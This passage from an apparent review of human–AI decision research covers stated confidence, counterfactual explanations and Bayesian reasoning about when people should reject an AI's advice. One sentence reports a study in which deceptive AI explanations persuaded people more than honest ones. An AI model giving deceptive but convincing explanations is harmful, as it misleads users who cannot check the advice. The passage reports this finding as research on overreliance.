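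The missing participants can't account for the main result, however. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues report that 21 people with the faulty robot remained in the three-sensor group and 23 in the confidence group, out of about 25 assigned to each. If everyone missing had failed all three missions, the success rates would have been 79% and 89%, still far above 52%.

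### Cadets who stopped following bad advice

In *Is It My looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested how a robot's stated confidence affected the West Point cadets described earlier. (The paper reports 61 participants, but its counts of women and men add up to 53, the figure Gurney and colleagues give.) Each cadet worked with eight robots, half of which stated their confidence. The robots were wrong at 3 of the 15 buildings in every mission.

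The gear took 40 seconds to put on and take off, and cadets lost three minutes if they were injured. These are the same times as in the earlier scout robot example, where wearing gear saved time on average if the chance of danger was above 22%. Cadets had ten minutes to search all 15 buildings. Wearing gear at every building would have used all ten minutes, and three injuries would have used nine.

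| | No explanation | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Right advice followed (estimate) | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong advice followed (estimate) | About 100% | 35% |
| Faulty part identified | 41.4% | 27.5% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |

When the system stated its confidence, compliance fell because cadets followed much less of its wrong advice, while following slightly more of its right advice. The two-option formulas give the shares of all decisions in which cadets followed each kind. Without an explanation, the shares were (0.893 + 0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.69 for right advice and (0.893 − 0.69 − 0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.20 for wrong advice. In a typical mission, that is about 10 of the 12 right recommendations and all 3 of the wrong ones. With stated confidence, the shares were 0.72 and 0.07, or nearly 11 of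 the right recommendations and 1 of the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues argue instead that the explanation helped cadets calibrate their trust, citing a compliance rate of 78.9%, close to the robot's accuracy of 80%. But cadets who followed a random 80% of the advice would have had about the same compliance rate and been right only 68% of the time.

The estimates assume that a correct decision is one that matches the true danger, meaning gear in dangerous buildings and none in safe ones. The 2016 paper defines it this way, but the cadet paper gives "ending in safety" as its example of a correct decision. If that were the whole definition, needless gear would count as correct too. Cadets would still have followed less of the robot's wrong advice when it stated its confidence, but the drop could be much smaller than the table suggests. Without an explanation, cadets made errors in 31% of decisions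 but departed from the advice in only 10.7%, so at least 20% of all decisions must have been errors made by following the robot. That is all of its wrong advice under either definition. With stated confidence, cadets made errors in only 14.9% of decisions, so they can have followed at most three-quarters of the wrong advice.

### A useful number need not be an accurate one

Given the stakes in the task, a cadet should wear gear whenever the robot's confidence that a building is safe is below 78%, even if it recommends going in without gear. An accurate confidence level therefore lets her apply her own decision threshold and partly substitutes for a belief counterfactual, provided that she knows the stakes and does the arithmetic.

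But the cadets had good reason not to take the figures literally. If the estimates above are right, the robot was wrong in about 62% of the cases in which cadets rejected its advice after hearing its confidence. A robot should normally report that a building is safe only if it calculates that the building is more likely safe than not, so its confidence figures in those cases were probably too high. Its faulty sensor could explain this, because the robot's calculations did not account for the fault. Since cadets found out at every building whether the advice was right, they could learn which confidence levels tended to come before a mistake. Someone who never found out could not learn this, and might do worse with the same figures.

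Knowing when to doubt the robot did not help cadets identify its faults. After each mission, the researchers asked which part needed repair. Cadets chose correctly 27.5% of the time when the robot had stated its confidence and 41.4% of the time when it had not, although they felt that they understood its decisions better when it stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets without an explanation had to diagnose the problem themselves. Poorer diagnosis matters if the user also maintains the system or has to report its faults. The three-sensor explanation might have helped the cadets more, but they never received it, and the 2016 experiment did not test whether people could identify the broken camera.

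### Did the explanations create too much trust?

People in the 2016 experiment rated their trust in the faulty robot's ability at 4.3 out of 7 without an explanation and about 6.1 when the explanation included three sensors or a confidence level. The perfect robot averaged 6.5. It may seem worrying that an explanation could raise trust in a faulty robot almost to the level of a perfect one.

*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust* analyzes results from the 105 people who worked with the faulty robot and suggests a more reassuring reading. In the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with how often people had decided correctly, but at only 0.28 with how often they had complied. The people who reported the most trust were those who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the right one that came next. By high trust, they may have meant that they could work well with the robot despite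 its faults.

People's own success could also have affected their ratings. In the same experiment, *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* found that people who had made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after allowing for the type of robot and how often they had complied. Each extra correct decision out of 24 was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. The robots had behaved identically, so their benevolence could not have differed.

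### When a confidence figure does not help

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, partly by the same researchers. In it, 272 people used a table of facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI system was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Its confidence was suitably low for four of its eight mistakes and misleadingly high for the other four.

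| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no help, and only they beat the AI's own 80%. Like the two-sensor report, the overall accuracy figure is the same in every case, so it cannot help anyone decide which answers to reject. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its confidence were less likely to follow it than people who saw only the answer if that confidence was low, and more likely if it was high. They still did better overall because the confidence figure was right often enough.

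Other experiments have found no gain. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also reports that people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged, but were no more accurate.

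The scout robot's partner knew even less about the buildings, but the robot's stated confidence helped her a great deal, probably because she had a safe option when the robot was unsure. The gear always worked and took a minute at most, while a mistake would either delay her three minutes or kill her. A person who learns that an image label is doubtful has no safe option and still has to guess.

Explanations can also increase people's confidence without improving their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but did not increase accuracy further. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. The three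 groups did not differ in how confident they were in their decisions or in how much they thought they had relied on the AI. Given the cadet experiment, it would be unwise to infer from these ratings that the groups made equally good decisions.

### Arrows or a map of the odds?

A robot that guides someone through a space can show its whole belief about that space as a map. Aaquib Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes tested this in 2022 with a version of the computer game Minesweeper. Their game was the forerunner of the treasure hunt that Luebbers describes in his thesis. Nineteen people wore headsets that projected a grid of 45 boxes onto the floor. Four of the boxes contained mines. At each turn, the player either took a step or opened the box where she stood to defuse any mine inside. A simulated drone flew ahead, moving three squares for each square she moved.

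The drone's sensor missed 1% of mines and gave a false alarm at 10% of empty boxes. With 4 mines and 41 empty boxes, one scan of the whole grid would produce about four true alarms and four false ones, so a box with one alarm would have about an even chance of holding a mine. An arrow looks the same whether it points to that box or to one that almost certainly holds a mine, but a map coloured by probability shows the difference.

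Every player had one round with arrows, one with the map and one with both.

| | Arrows | Map | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Moves that followed the arrows | 83% | – | 78% |
| The same, leaving out attempts to defuse | 90% | – | 83% |
| Final ranking for trust (3 is best) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |

The comparison between the arrows and the map is sounder because players used the two in random order. They trusted the map more but took almost two seconds longer per move with it. One player complained that with the arrows alone "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind".

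All participants used the combined display last, after two rounds of practice, so they may have finished faster with it partly because they had more experience. Nobody played without guidance except during a brief practice, so the results cannot show how much any display helped.

The researchers also tested whether the map made people more willing to depart from the arrows. Compliance was 5 points lower with both displays than with arrows alone (p = 0.20), or 7 points lower excluding attempts to defuse (p = 0.056). Both tests were one-tailed, checking only for a decrease. Luebbers writes that the results "nearly validate" the prediction of lower compliance. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, lists the prediction as validated, which is too strong.

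It is also unclear whether the departures were wise. With arrows alone, players who complied more finished in fewer moves (a correlation of −0.49), while with both displays there was little relationship (−0.11). Luebbers interprets this as a sign that people can deviate without doing worse when they have the map to guide them. With so few players, however, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.24 if the rounds are treated as independent). The drone's advice was also sensible given the evidence throughout, so the game could not show whether a map helps people reject advice that is not sensible.

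After the study, Luebbers and colleagues proposed adding a spoken alert and a display that switched between the old and new odds whenever the route changed. A similar display, the environment-based justification in the later treasure hunt, showed no clear benefit.

### Describing the situation or prescribing an action

The minesweeper study calls a map "descriptive" guidance because it describes the situation, and an arrow "prescriptive" because it shows people what to do. In 2022, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey compared the two kinds in a larger experiment, *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*. In an online game, 180 people defended cities from missiles while drifting clouds hid part of the screen. About 30% of the missiles were not heading for a city and were best ignored. Each person saw one of six displays and sometimes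 had help from an automatic aiming agent that was right 80% of the time.

The figures below come from the sessions without the aiming agent. They show how each display changed people's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threatening missiles they hit with the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles.

| Display | The paper's label | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
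| Numbers showing which missiles to target first | Descriptive | +0.05 |
| Lines showing where missiles are heading | Descriptive | +0.04 |
| Graph of the team's performance | Descriptive | +0.01 |
| Squares whose size shows a missile's priority | Prescriptive | +0.04 |
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | Prescriptive | −0.04 |
| Lines showing the agent's planned order of targets | Prescriptive | −0.08 |

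Daronnat and colleagues conclude that descriptive displays work better, although they state the opposite in one sentence of their discussion. On these figures, the descriptive displays raised the score by 0.03 on average and the prescriptive ones lowered it by 0.03.

That result depends on how the paper classifies two of the displays. Numbers showing which missile to shoot first seem to prescribe an action, and shapes marking which missiles are threats seem to describe the situation. Swapping those two labels gives both kinds of display the same average change, just above zero. The results for individual displays are more informative than the category averages. Lines showing where missiles were heading helped people choose their targets, while showing the agent's planned sequence made them miss more of the threatening missiles.

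Daronnat and colleagues measured reliance by how long people took control of the aim. The aiming agent made mistakes, but this measure doesn't show whether people took over when the agent was wrong, so we can't use it to tell which displays help people catch bad advice.

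## Do counterfactual explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Counterfactual explanations have sometimes helped people reject wrong advice, but nearly all the direct evidence comes from tasks in which the person could see the whole case. Participants had a video of the patient, a list of symptoms or a complete maze, so the explanation only had to help them use evidence they already had. The person at the scout robot's door can't see inside, and whether the results apply to her depends on why counterfactuals help. There is also little evidence overall. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactual explanations include any evaluation with users.

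### Judging a stroke patient's movements

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to watch videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. Participants judged how fully the patient could make the movement and whether the patient compensated, for example by leaning. They first answered from the video alone, then saw an AI system's assessment and gave a final answer.

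In one condition, the system showed a chart of the three measurements that most affected its assessment. In the other, it added a counterfactual, such as how much lower two joint measurements would have to be for the assessment to change from full to limited motion. Each person judged eight cases per condition, and the system was wrong in five of the eight.

The paper reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is actually the fall in wrong decisions of every kind, 29 out of 136, and it combines two opposite effects:

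| | Extra wrong outputs rejected with counterfactuals | Extra right outputs rejected with counterfactuals | Net gain in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 5 of 56 |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 24 of 80 |
| Everyone | 39 of 85 (46%) | 10 of 51 (20%) | 29 of 136 |

The over-reliance rate fell by 46 percentage points, but the under-reliance rate rose by 20. Therapists rejected more of both the right and the wrong outputs, in almost equal proportion, so the counterfactuals seem to have made them more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors. They still made more right decisions because most of the outputs were wrong.

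With a more accurate system, the same changes could make decisions worse. If the percentages in the table stayed constant, counterfactuals would improve the therapists' decisions only when the system was right less than 52% of the time, and laypeople's decisions only when it was right less than 81% of the time. Lee and Chew had selected the cases so that most outputs were wrong, and their system was much more accurate in ordinary testing.

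The F1 scores also give reason to doubt the size of the effect. On the cases with wrong outputs, laypeople's F1 score fell by 18 points out of 100 between their first and final answers when they saw only the chart, and by 14 points when they also saw counterfactuals. If counterfactuals had led them to reject 56% more of the wrong outputs, the two falls should have differed by far more than 4 points. F1 scores don't convert exactly into counts, but much of the difference in the table was probably already present in people's first answers, perhaps because one set of videos was easier. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points with the chart and 2.8 with counterfactuals. Both comparisons still favour counterfactuals, but modestly.

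Participants took 75 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 57 without, so the extra time could have helped them as much as the content of the explanations. They also trusted the system less with counterfactuals (45 out of 100, compared with 74), which was sensible because it was right in only three out of eight cases.

### House prices with some features hidden

A counterfactual usually gives a single value, such as "The predicted price would have been €50,000 lower if the living area had been 95 square metres." An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres. Röber and colleagues compared both types with feature importance scores and with no explanation in an experiment where 236 online workers estimated Dutch house prices.

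In the first part, people saw an AI's predicted price, and some groups also saw an explanation. Those with interval counterfactuals estimated the true price significantly more accurately than those with no explanation, but those with single-value counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079). The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, although the paper calls intervals superior. The paper also treats better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model. The second part tested this more directly by having people predict the AI's price before seeing it, and no group did better than any other.

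The last part of the study measured reliance. For each of 30 houses, people chose whether they or the AI would estimate the price, without seeing the AI's prediction or an explanation. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group that had never received explanations. But this difference disappeared for the half of the houses where the researchers hid three of the ten features. For those houses, every group chose the AI most of the time.

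Those trials come closest to testing partial observability, and they suggest that people who lack information may defer to a system regardless of the explanations they have seen. They don't show whether people can reject wrong advice, because participants had no prediction to reject and the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy.

### Giving reasons against the advice

A system can also tell people why its own advice might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) call this a counter-explanation in *Adjust for Trust*. For example, a system might suggest a diagnosis of bronchitis, give its reasons, and add that another condition is possible. A counter-explanation encourages people to consider an alternative, as a counterfactual may, but it doesn't have to say what would have changed the advice.

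Laypeople answered two-option science questions, and doctors used a list of symptoms to choose among four diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the misdiagnoses they had initially disagreed with when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

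Showing counter-explanations only when trust was above eight reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%, depending on the task and the AI. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell by 19–36%. Since the sum fell by more than over-reliance did, under-reliance must also have fallen in at least one setting, so people there were not simply becoming more sceptical, whereas the therapists seem to have been.

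The benefit shrank when counter-explanations appeared on every problem, and with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than those who saw no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine these warnings less closely when they see them constantly. For people whose trust was below five, the researchers instead gave reasons supporting the advice, which reduced under-reliance by 13–31%.

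Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In the science task, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance, although it gave them no new information. A working system would have to detect when trust is high. The researchers relied on people's own ratings of their trust, and their attempts to estimate it from behaviour were not accurate enough.

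### Better scores without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from AI systems that combine several types of data. People made appropriate decisions 61.8% of the time when they saw only the overall advice, and 66.9% of the time when they also saw separate advice for each type of data and explanations in ordinary language. But they also followed the advice more often whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8%, and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%.

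Judging from these figures, the advice was right about 75% of the time, so greater compliance improved the overall score. Among Lee and Chew's therapists, greater scepticism improved the score because most of the advice was wrong. In both cases, people became little or no better at telling right advice from wrong.

*ACTER* (2024) generated counterfactuals for agents that learn by trial and error, showing users how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome. People rated these counterfactuals as more useful and more detailed than explanations that offered nothing to act on, but the counterfactuals did not make them any better at identifying or correcting the agent's failures.

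### Why a counterfactual might help

Counterfactuals may help by making people consider the alternative before they accept the advice. Lee and Chew designed their experiment around this idea. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 people in which explanations compared the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made. People who saw these comparisons became better at deciding on their own than people who saw only a justification of the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This supports the idea that comparisons make people think, but it is evidence about learning rather than about rejecting wrong advice.

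A counterfactual might also expose an implausible decision rule, as in the example of Stein's robot and the classroom. But people often miss such clues. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants judged people's ages from photographs with help from a model that highlighted parts of each image. When asked how understandable and reasonable the highlighting was, they rated random highlighting 4.71 out of 7 on average and good highlighting 5.37. Faulty explanations did not significantly lower their trust in the model.

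People may also have trouble separating the quality of an explanation from the accuracy of the prediction. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate counterfactuals on five questions, including whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was satisfying. A single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of the variation in the ratings. This could be because good explanations accompanied accurate predictions, or because people believed predictions when they liked the explanations.

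The mechanism with the best evidence is that an explanation can make advice cheaper to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking takes effort, and that they weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. In a simplified version of the argument, q is the probability that the advice is wrong, L is what the person gains by catching an error, and k is the cost of checking. She should check if

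q × L > k

If the advice is wrong one time in five, checking it is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only up to a fifth of a cent when a correct answer earns 1 cent. An explanation helps if it reduces the effort needed to check the advice.

Researchers asked people to find the way out of mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path followed wrong suggestions less often. The path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, which people could solve more easily alone.

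The format also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same path but took more effort to follow, and people who received them relied on wrong suggestions as much as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. They faced only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true rate of accepting them could still be a few per cent. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for a correct answer also reduced over-reliance, which is consistent with the argument.

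The maze explanations were not counterfactual, and mazes are an unusually favourable case because people can prove the AI wrong from the path alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their account applies to uncertain decisions, and they caution that contrastive explanations don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right.

### When the deciding fact is hidden

No experiment described here combines counterfactuals, hidden facts and wrong advice. The last column of this table is therefore inference.

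| How the counterfactual might help | Evidence when people can see the case | If the deciding fact is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the person consider the alternative | Some support, though a pause alone also helped | She becomes more sceptical of right and wrong advice alike, unless she has other evidence |
| It exposes an implausible rule | Weak, because people often accept faulty explanations | She can still notice a bad rule, but not a bad sensor reading |
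| It makes checking cheaper | Good support from large mazes, using other explanations | She cannot check the hidden fact, but may learn of another check |

If the scout robot says after every alarm, "Had my sensor read clear, I would have said safe," the explanation only restates the sensor reading, so someone with no other evidence still can't tell a false alarm from a true one.

So considering the alternative would not help her. If the sentence made her more likely to go in without gear, her over-reliance rate would fall, but she would lose time on average because wearing gear is the better choice after an alarm. The 2016 scout robot experiment supports this reasoning for plain reports, since the two-sensor report could not reveal gunmen and did not significantly improve decisions.

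Making the explanation easier to read would not help either. The earlier formula assumes that a check always reveals an error. If it does so with probability r, the person should check only if

q × r × L > k

In the maze, r is close to one. For a sensor reading that she cannot see, r is zero, so checking is not worth any effort, however high the stakes. She also would not notice a false statement about the reading, for example if a software fault made the robot report an alarm that never sounded. She could spot an invented path through the maze because it would cross a wall. Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the advice, and that most tasks don't allow this easily.

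A person can, however, recognise a bad rule without seeing inside the building. Suppose the robot has moved to the town where only 2% of buildings are dangerous, but its rule still uses 30%. It could say, "If fewer than 3% of the buildings here were dangerous, I would have said safe." Anyone who knows the town can see that this is already true, so the advice is wrong. This lets them catch an error that the robot would otherwise repeat at every alarm, although they still cannot identify a false alarm.

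A counterfactual can also show the user which further checks could change the advice. After one alarm, a single clear scan would not change the robot's advice, but two would. If the robot explains this, the user knows not to wait for only one scan.

The number of changes needed to reverse the advice can also show how strong the evidence is. If the robot scans every building twice, it recommends gear at 43 out of 100 buildings. At 25 of these, both scans raise an alarm, so both would have to read clear to reverse the advice. At the other 18, the scans disagree, and changing one reading would be enough. About 13 of the 43 recommendations are false alarms, and nearly all of those are among the 18. A person who noticed how many readings would have to change could therefore reject most of the false alarms.

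But she shouldn't reject the advice, because wearing gear is still the better choice when the scans disagree. Rejecting it at all 18 buildings would reduce her over-reliance rate, judged by what was inside, but make her slower overall. A stated probability of 30% would give her the same warning as the counterfactual, and she could compare it with the threshold. Stated confidence already helped the West Point cadets, so a counterfactual would be worth adding only if it helped more.

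### Persuasion without evidence

Counterfactuals could also make people less likely to reject wrong advice. A robot that says "Had my sensor read clear, I would have said safe" sounds responsive to evidence, but a person who knows that the robot recommends gear only after an alarm learns nothing new from this explanation. The explanation could still raise her estimate of the danger above 79%, even though it gives her no reason to change it.

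Other kinds of explanation also often make people trust wrong advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a simulation of clinical decision support, found that written explanations led clinicians to rely on the AI far too much, though they could help when combined with images showing what the AI had focused on. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that when the model was wrong, more explanation tended to make people more confident in it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that text explanations seemed most convincing to people new to AI, whether or not the AI was right. People with experience did somewhat better with text, switching to the AI's answer 51.1% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 36.9% of the time when it misled them.

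*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) tested people on news headlines and trivia, and found deceptive AI explanations more convincing than honest ones. Someone judging an unfamiliar headline without looking it up is in much the same position as a user who gets advice from an AI but cannot see the whole situation.

The evidence on counterfactuals specifically is less direct. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people trusted counterfactual explanations more than causal ones, but predicted the system's decisions only slightly better with them. In *Show Me How* (2025), novices seemed inclined to rely too much on counterfactuals that a chatbot helped explain, but the study did not measure over-reliance. Neither study shows that counterfactuals make people accept more wrong advice.

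Two findings also suggest that fluent explanations don't always persuade. Lee and Chew's participants trusted the system much less when it added counterfactuals, and the written directions in the maze experiment did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. In both cases, though, people could compare the explanation with what they saw. For situations where they can't, a useful experiment would compare a counterfactual with an uninformative sentence of the same length, such as "I have assessed this building carefully and recommend that you wear the gear." If both raised compliance equally after true and false alarms, the counterfactual's content would have had no effect on compliance.

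## What if the person knows something the system does not?

The person at the door can't see inside the building, but she may have information the scout robot lacks. She may have spoken to someone who just left, or watched people come and go all morning. If that evidence is strong enough, she should reject the robot's advice, even though it was right given everything the robot had observed.

After an alarm, the robot puts the probability of danger at 79%, and gear is worth wearing above 22%. The simplest way to add her evidence is to work in odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. Of the 34 buildings in a hundred where the alarm sounds, 27 are dangerous and 7 are safe, so the odds of danger are 27/7. At the threshold, the odds are 2/7. By Bayes' theorem,

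odds with her evidence = 27/7 × P(evidence | danger) / P(evidence | safe)

The result falls below 2/7 only if her evidence is more than 13.5 times as likely in a safe building as in a dangerous one.

Suppose she sees customers leaving calmly, which happens at 60% of safe buildings and 3% of dangerous ones. This is 20 times as likely at a safe building, so the probability of danger drops to 16% and she should go in without gear. If it happened at 6% of dangerous buildings, it would be only 10 times as likely at a safe one, the probability of danger would be 28%, and she should wear the gear. A clear reading from the robot's sensor is nine times as likely at a safe building, so her evidence has to be stronger than a second clear reading to justify going in without gear.

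If she applies this rule with the 3% figure, she rejects the advice at about 5 of the 34 alarms, and about four of those buildings are safe. Her compliance after an alarm falls from 100% to 85%, and she saves about 55 seconds per hundred buildings. A researcher who judged the advice by the robot's evidence alone would count all five rejections as under-reliance.

### How strong must her evidence be?

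The robot can recommend the same thing in situations that call for very different amounts of evidence to overrule it.

| Robot's readings | Probability of danger | Advice | Evidence that would justify rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 97% | Gear | More than 121.5 times as likely in a safe building |
| One alarm | 79% | Gear | More than 13.5 times as likely in a safe building |
| One alarm, one clear | 30% | Gear | More than 1.5 times as likely in a safe building |
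| One clear | 5% | No gear | More than 6 times as likely in a dangerous building |

She can work this out from a counterfactual that includes both the current belief and the threshold, such as "I put the danger at 79%. Had it been below 22%, I would have said safe." The threshold alone is not enough, because it is 22% in every row.

A comparison of expected outcomes doesn't give her this information. After one alarm, the robot could say that wearing gear saves 103 seconds on average. But the average saving would also be 103 seconds if the gear took 5 seconds to put on and an injury delayed her by 136 seconds. In that case, to justify skipping the gear, she would need evidence about 101 times as likely in a safe building as in a dangerous one. She can work back from the saving to the 79% only if she already knows how long the gear takes to put on and how long an injury would delay her.

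Few people would do this arithmetic before entering a building that might be dangerous. The robot could do it and tell the user, "Go in without gear only if you've seen something at least 14 times as common at safe buildings as at dangerous ones." She would still have to judge how much more common her evidence is at safe buildings, and none of the experiments described here tested whether people can do that.

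### Do people trust their own evidence too much?

If she thinks her evidence is 20 times as likely in a safe building when it is only 5 times as likely, she will go in without gear while the chance of danger is still 44%. This mistake loses her about 38 seconds on average. Several studies suggest that people do favour what they have seen themselves.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied drivers on a large Asian ridesharing platform that had begun recommending where they should go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own past experience of that place at that time, and when other drivers were doing something else. Some may have been right to refuse. The platform had designed its recommendations to make the whole system efficient, so following one could leave a driver worse off, and some drivers may have had better information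 about the area than the algorithm had.

In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), people drew balls from an urn and learned what a partner had drawn. They gave the partner's information 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws, so distrust of the partner's report is unlikely to be the main reason. Conflicting goals can't explain the results. But the partners were human, and people may treat a machine's evidence differently.

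Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had too little confidence in the AI. If that is generally true, explanations that aim to build trust in a system address the smaller part of the problem. Showing people how strong their own evidence would have to be to justify overriding it might help more.

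Designers can also adapt the advice to people's resistance. In *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri work out when a system should recommend a slightly worse action because people are more likely to follow it. That makes sense if the system has all the information the person has. When she knows something the system doesn't, some of her refusals improve the decision, and a designer who treats every refusal as a loss will try to prevent those too.

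### Counting the same evidence twice

The 13.5 figure relies on her evidence being independent of the robot's. Among safe buildings, she must be as likely to see the sign where the alarm sounds as where it doesn't, and the same must be true among dangerous buildings.

Suppose the robot scans twice, gets one alarm and one clear reading, and reports a 30% probability of danger. The person saw the green light for the clear reading and treats it as evidence the robot hasn't used. Since a clear reading is nine times as likely in a safe building as in a dangerous one, she lowers the 30% to about 5% and goes in without gear. But the robot had already counted that reading, so the chance of danger is still 30%, and she loses 14 seconds on average because of her mistake.

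She can also have evidence about the sensor rather than the building. Say she knows that fresh paint always sets off the alarm, and she can smell paint. She then can't learn anything from the alarm, but she also has no evidence that the building is safe. Her estimate goes back to the starting figure of 30%, so she should still wear the gear.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for double-counting among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists always saw a patient's chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray, so radiologists who saw the history had information the AI lacked. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

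Clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. On average, the AI's predictions did not, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine the two sources:

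log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, like the 13.5 at the door. An ideal decision-maker has b and d both equal to one, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was smaller than d, so they gave the AI too little weight. In that model they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

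Suppose half of patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each estimate a 70% chance that a particular patient has it, based on the same shadow on the X-ray. The combined estimate should still be 70%, because both relied on the same evidence. Someone who treated the two estimates as independent would multiply the odds, (7/3) × (7/3), and get 84%.

Agarwal and colleagues show that if people's only error were giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would still improve their decisions. But when people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, they can decide worse with the AI than without it. The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

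*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calculates when such advice does more harm than good. It defines overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has, and assumes that she ignores this overlap and so counts the shared information twice. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps her. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and she benefits only once the AI is capable enough for its new information to outweigh the double-counting. If it is large, it is always best to rely on either the person alone or the AI alone. A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less, because it may learn more from the same sources.

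### Telling people what the model cannot see

A system could remind people which facts it lacks, so that they know where their own judgement is needed. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, with 664 people who estimated the sale prices of 24 houses. Each person saw eight facts about a house and an estimate from a model that used only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 81% for a version that had all eight facts.

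For the first 12 houses, people learned the true price after each estimate. The results below come from the other 12, for which they got no feedback. One group received no prompts, one received a single prompt at the start listing the three missing facts, and one received that prompt plus a reminder with every house.

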